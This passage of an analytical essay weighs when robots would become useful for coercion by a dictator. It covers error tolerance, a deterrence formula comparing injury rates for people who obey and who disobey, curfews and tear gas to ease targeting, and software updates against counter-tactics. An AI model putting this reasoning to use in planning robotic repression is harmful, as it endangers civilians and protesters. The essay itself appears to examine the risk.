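The same robot could be useless to a family and attractive to a dictator, because they weigh success and failure differently. In a hypothetical example, a household robot that does a $2 chore but breaks a $98 vase when it fails has to succeed more than 98% of the time to be worth using. If a ruler values a cleared street nine times as much as he minds a botched attempt, a robot that clears streets is worth using if it succeeds more than 10% of the time.

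There is also a technical reason to expect coercion to come early. Rivière and Denain found that robots do best where small errors have little effect. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Advancing down a street to drive people away is more like crossing a room.

An operator who is willing to hurt people can accept a robot that breaks a man's wrist, but that willingness doesn't help when the robot loses its grip, falls over or follows the wrong man into a shop. Navlab V would have been no use as a driverless police van, even to an owner who didn't care about accidents, because it still needed a driver for the other 5% of the journey.

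Careless violence can also defeat its own purpose. People have a reason to obey if obeying makes them safer, and the size of that reason is

*D* = *q*(disobey) − *q*(obey)

where each *q* is the chance that the robots hurt someone who behaves in that way. If the robots injure 30% of the people who stay in a square and 1% of those who leave, leaving cuts the risk by 29 percentage points. If they injure 25% of those who leave, it cuts the risk by only five, and some people may decide to stay and fight. Robots that wounded the ruler's supporters or his own officers would cost him more still, which raises *C* in the earlier formula.

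A ruler can impose a curfew to make it easier for robots to tell who is disobeying, because anyone outdoors is breaking it. He could also use tear gas, which drives a crowd away without precise aim. These methods could be practical years before robots can make arrests, but they only clear the streets. The ruler would still need someone to find the organisers indoors and arrest them.

The error rate would also rise as opponents shared ways of defeating the robots. A robot that clears 60% of streets in its first week might clear far fewer in its fourth, unless its makers can update it as quickly as people find its weaknesses. Faster AI research would help the ruler most in that contest, because many of the fixes would be software.
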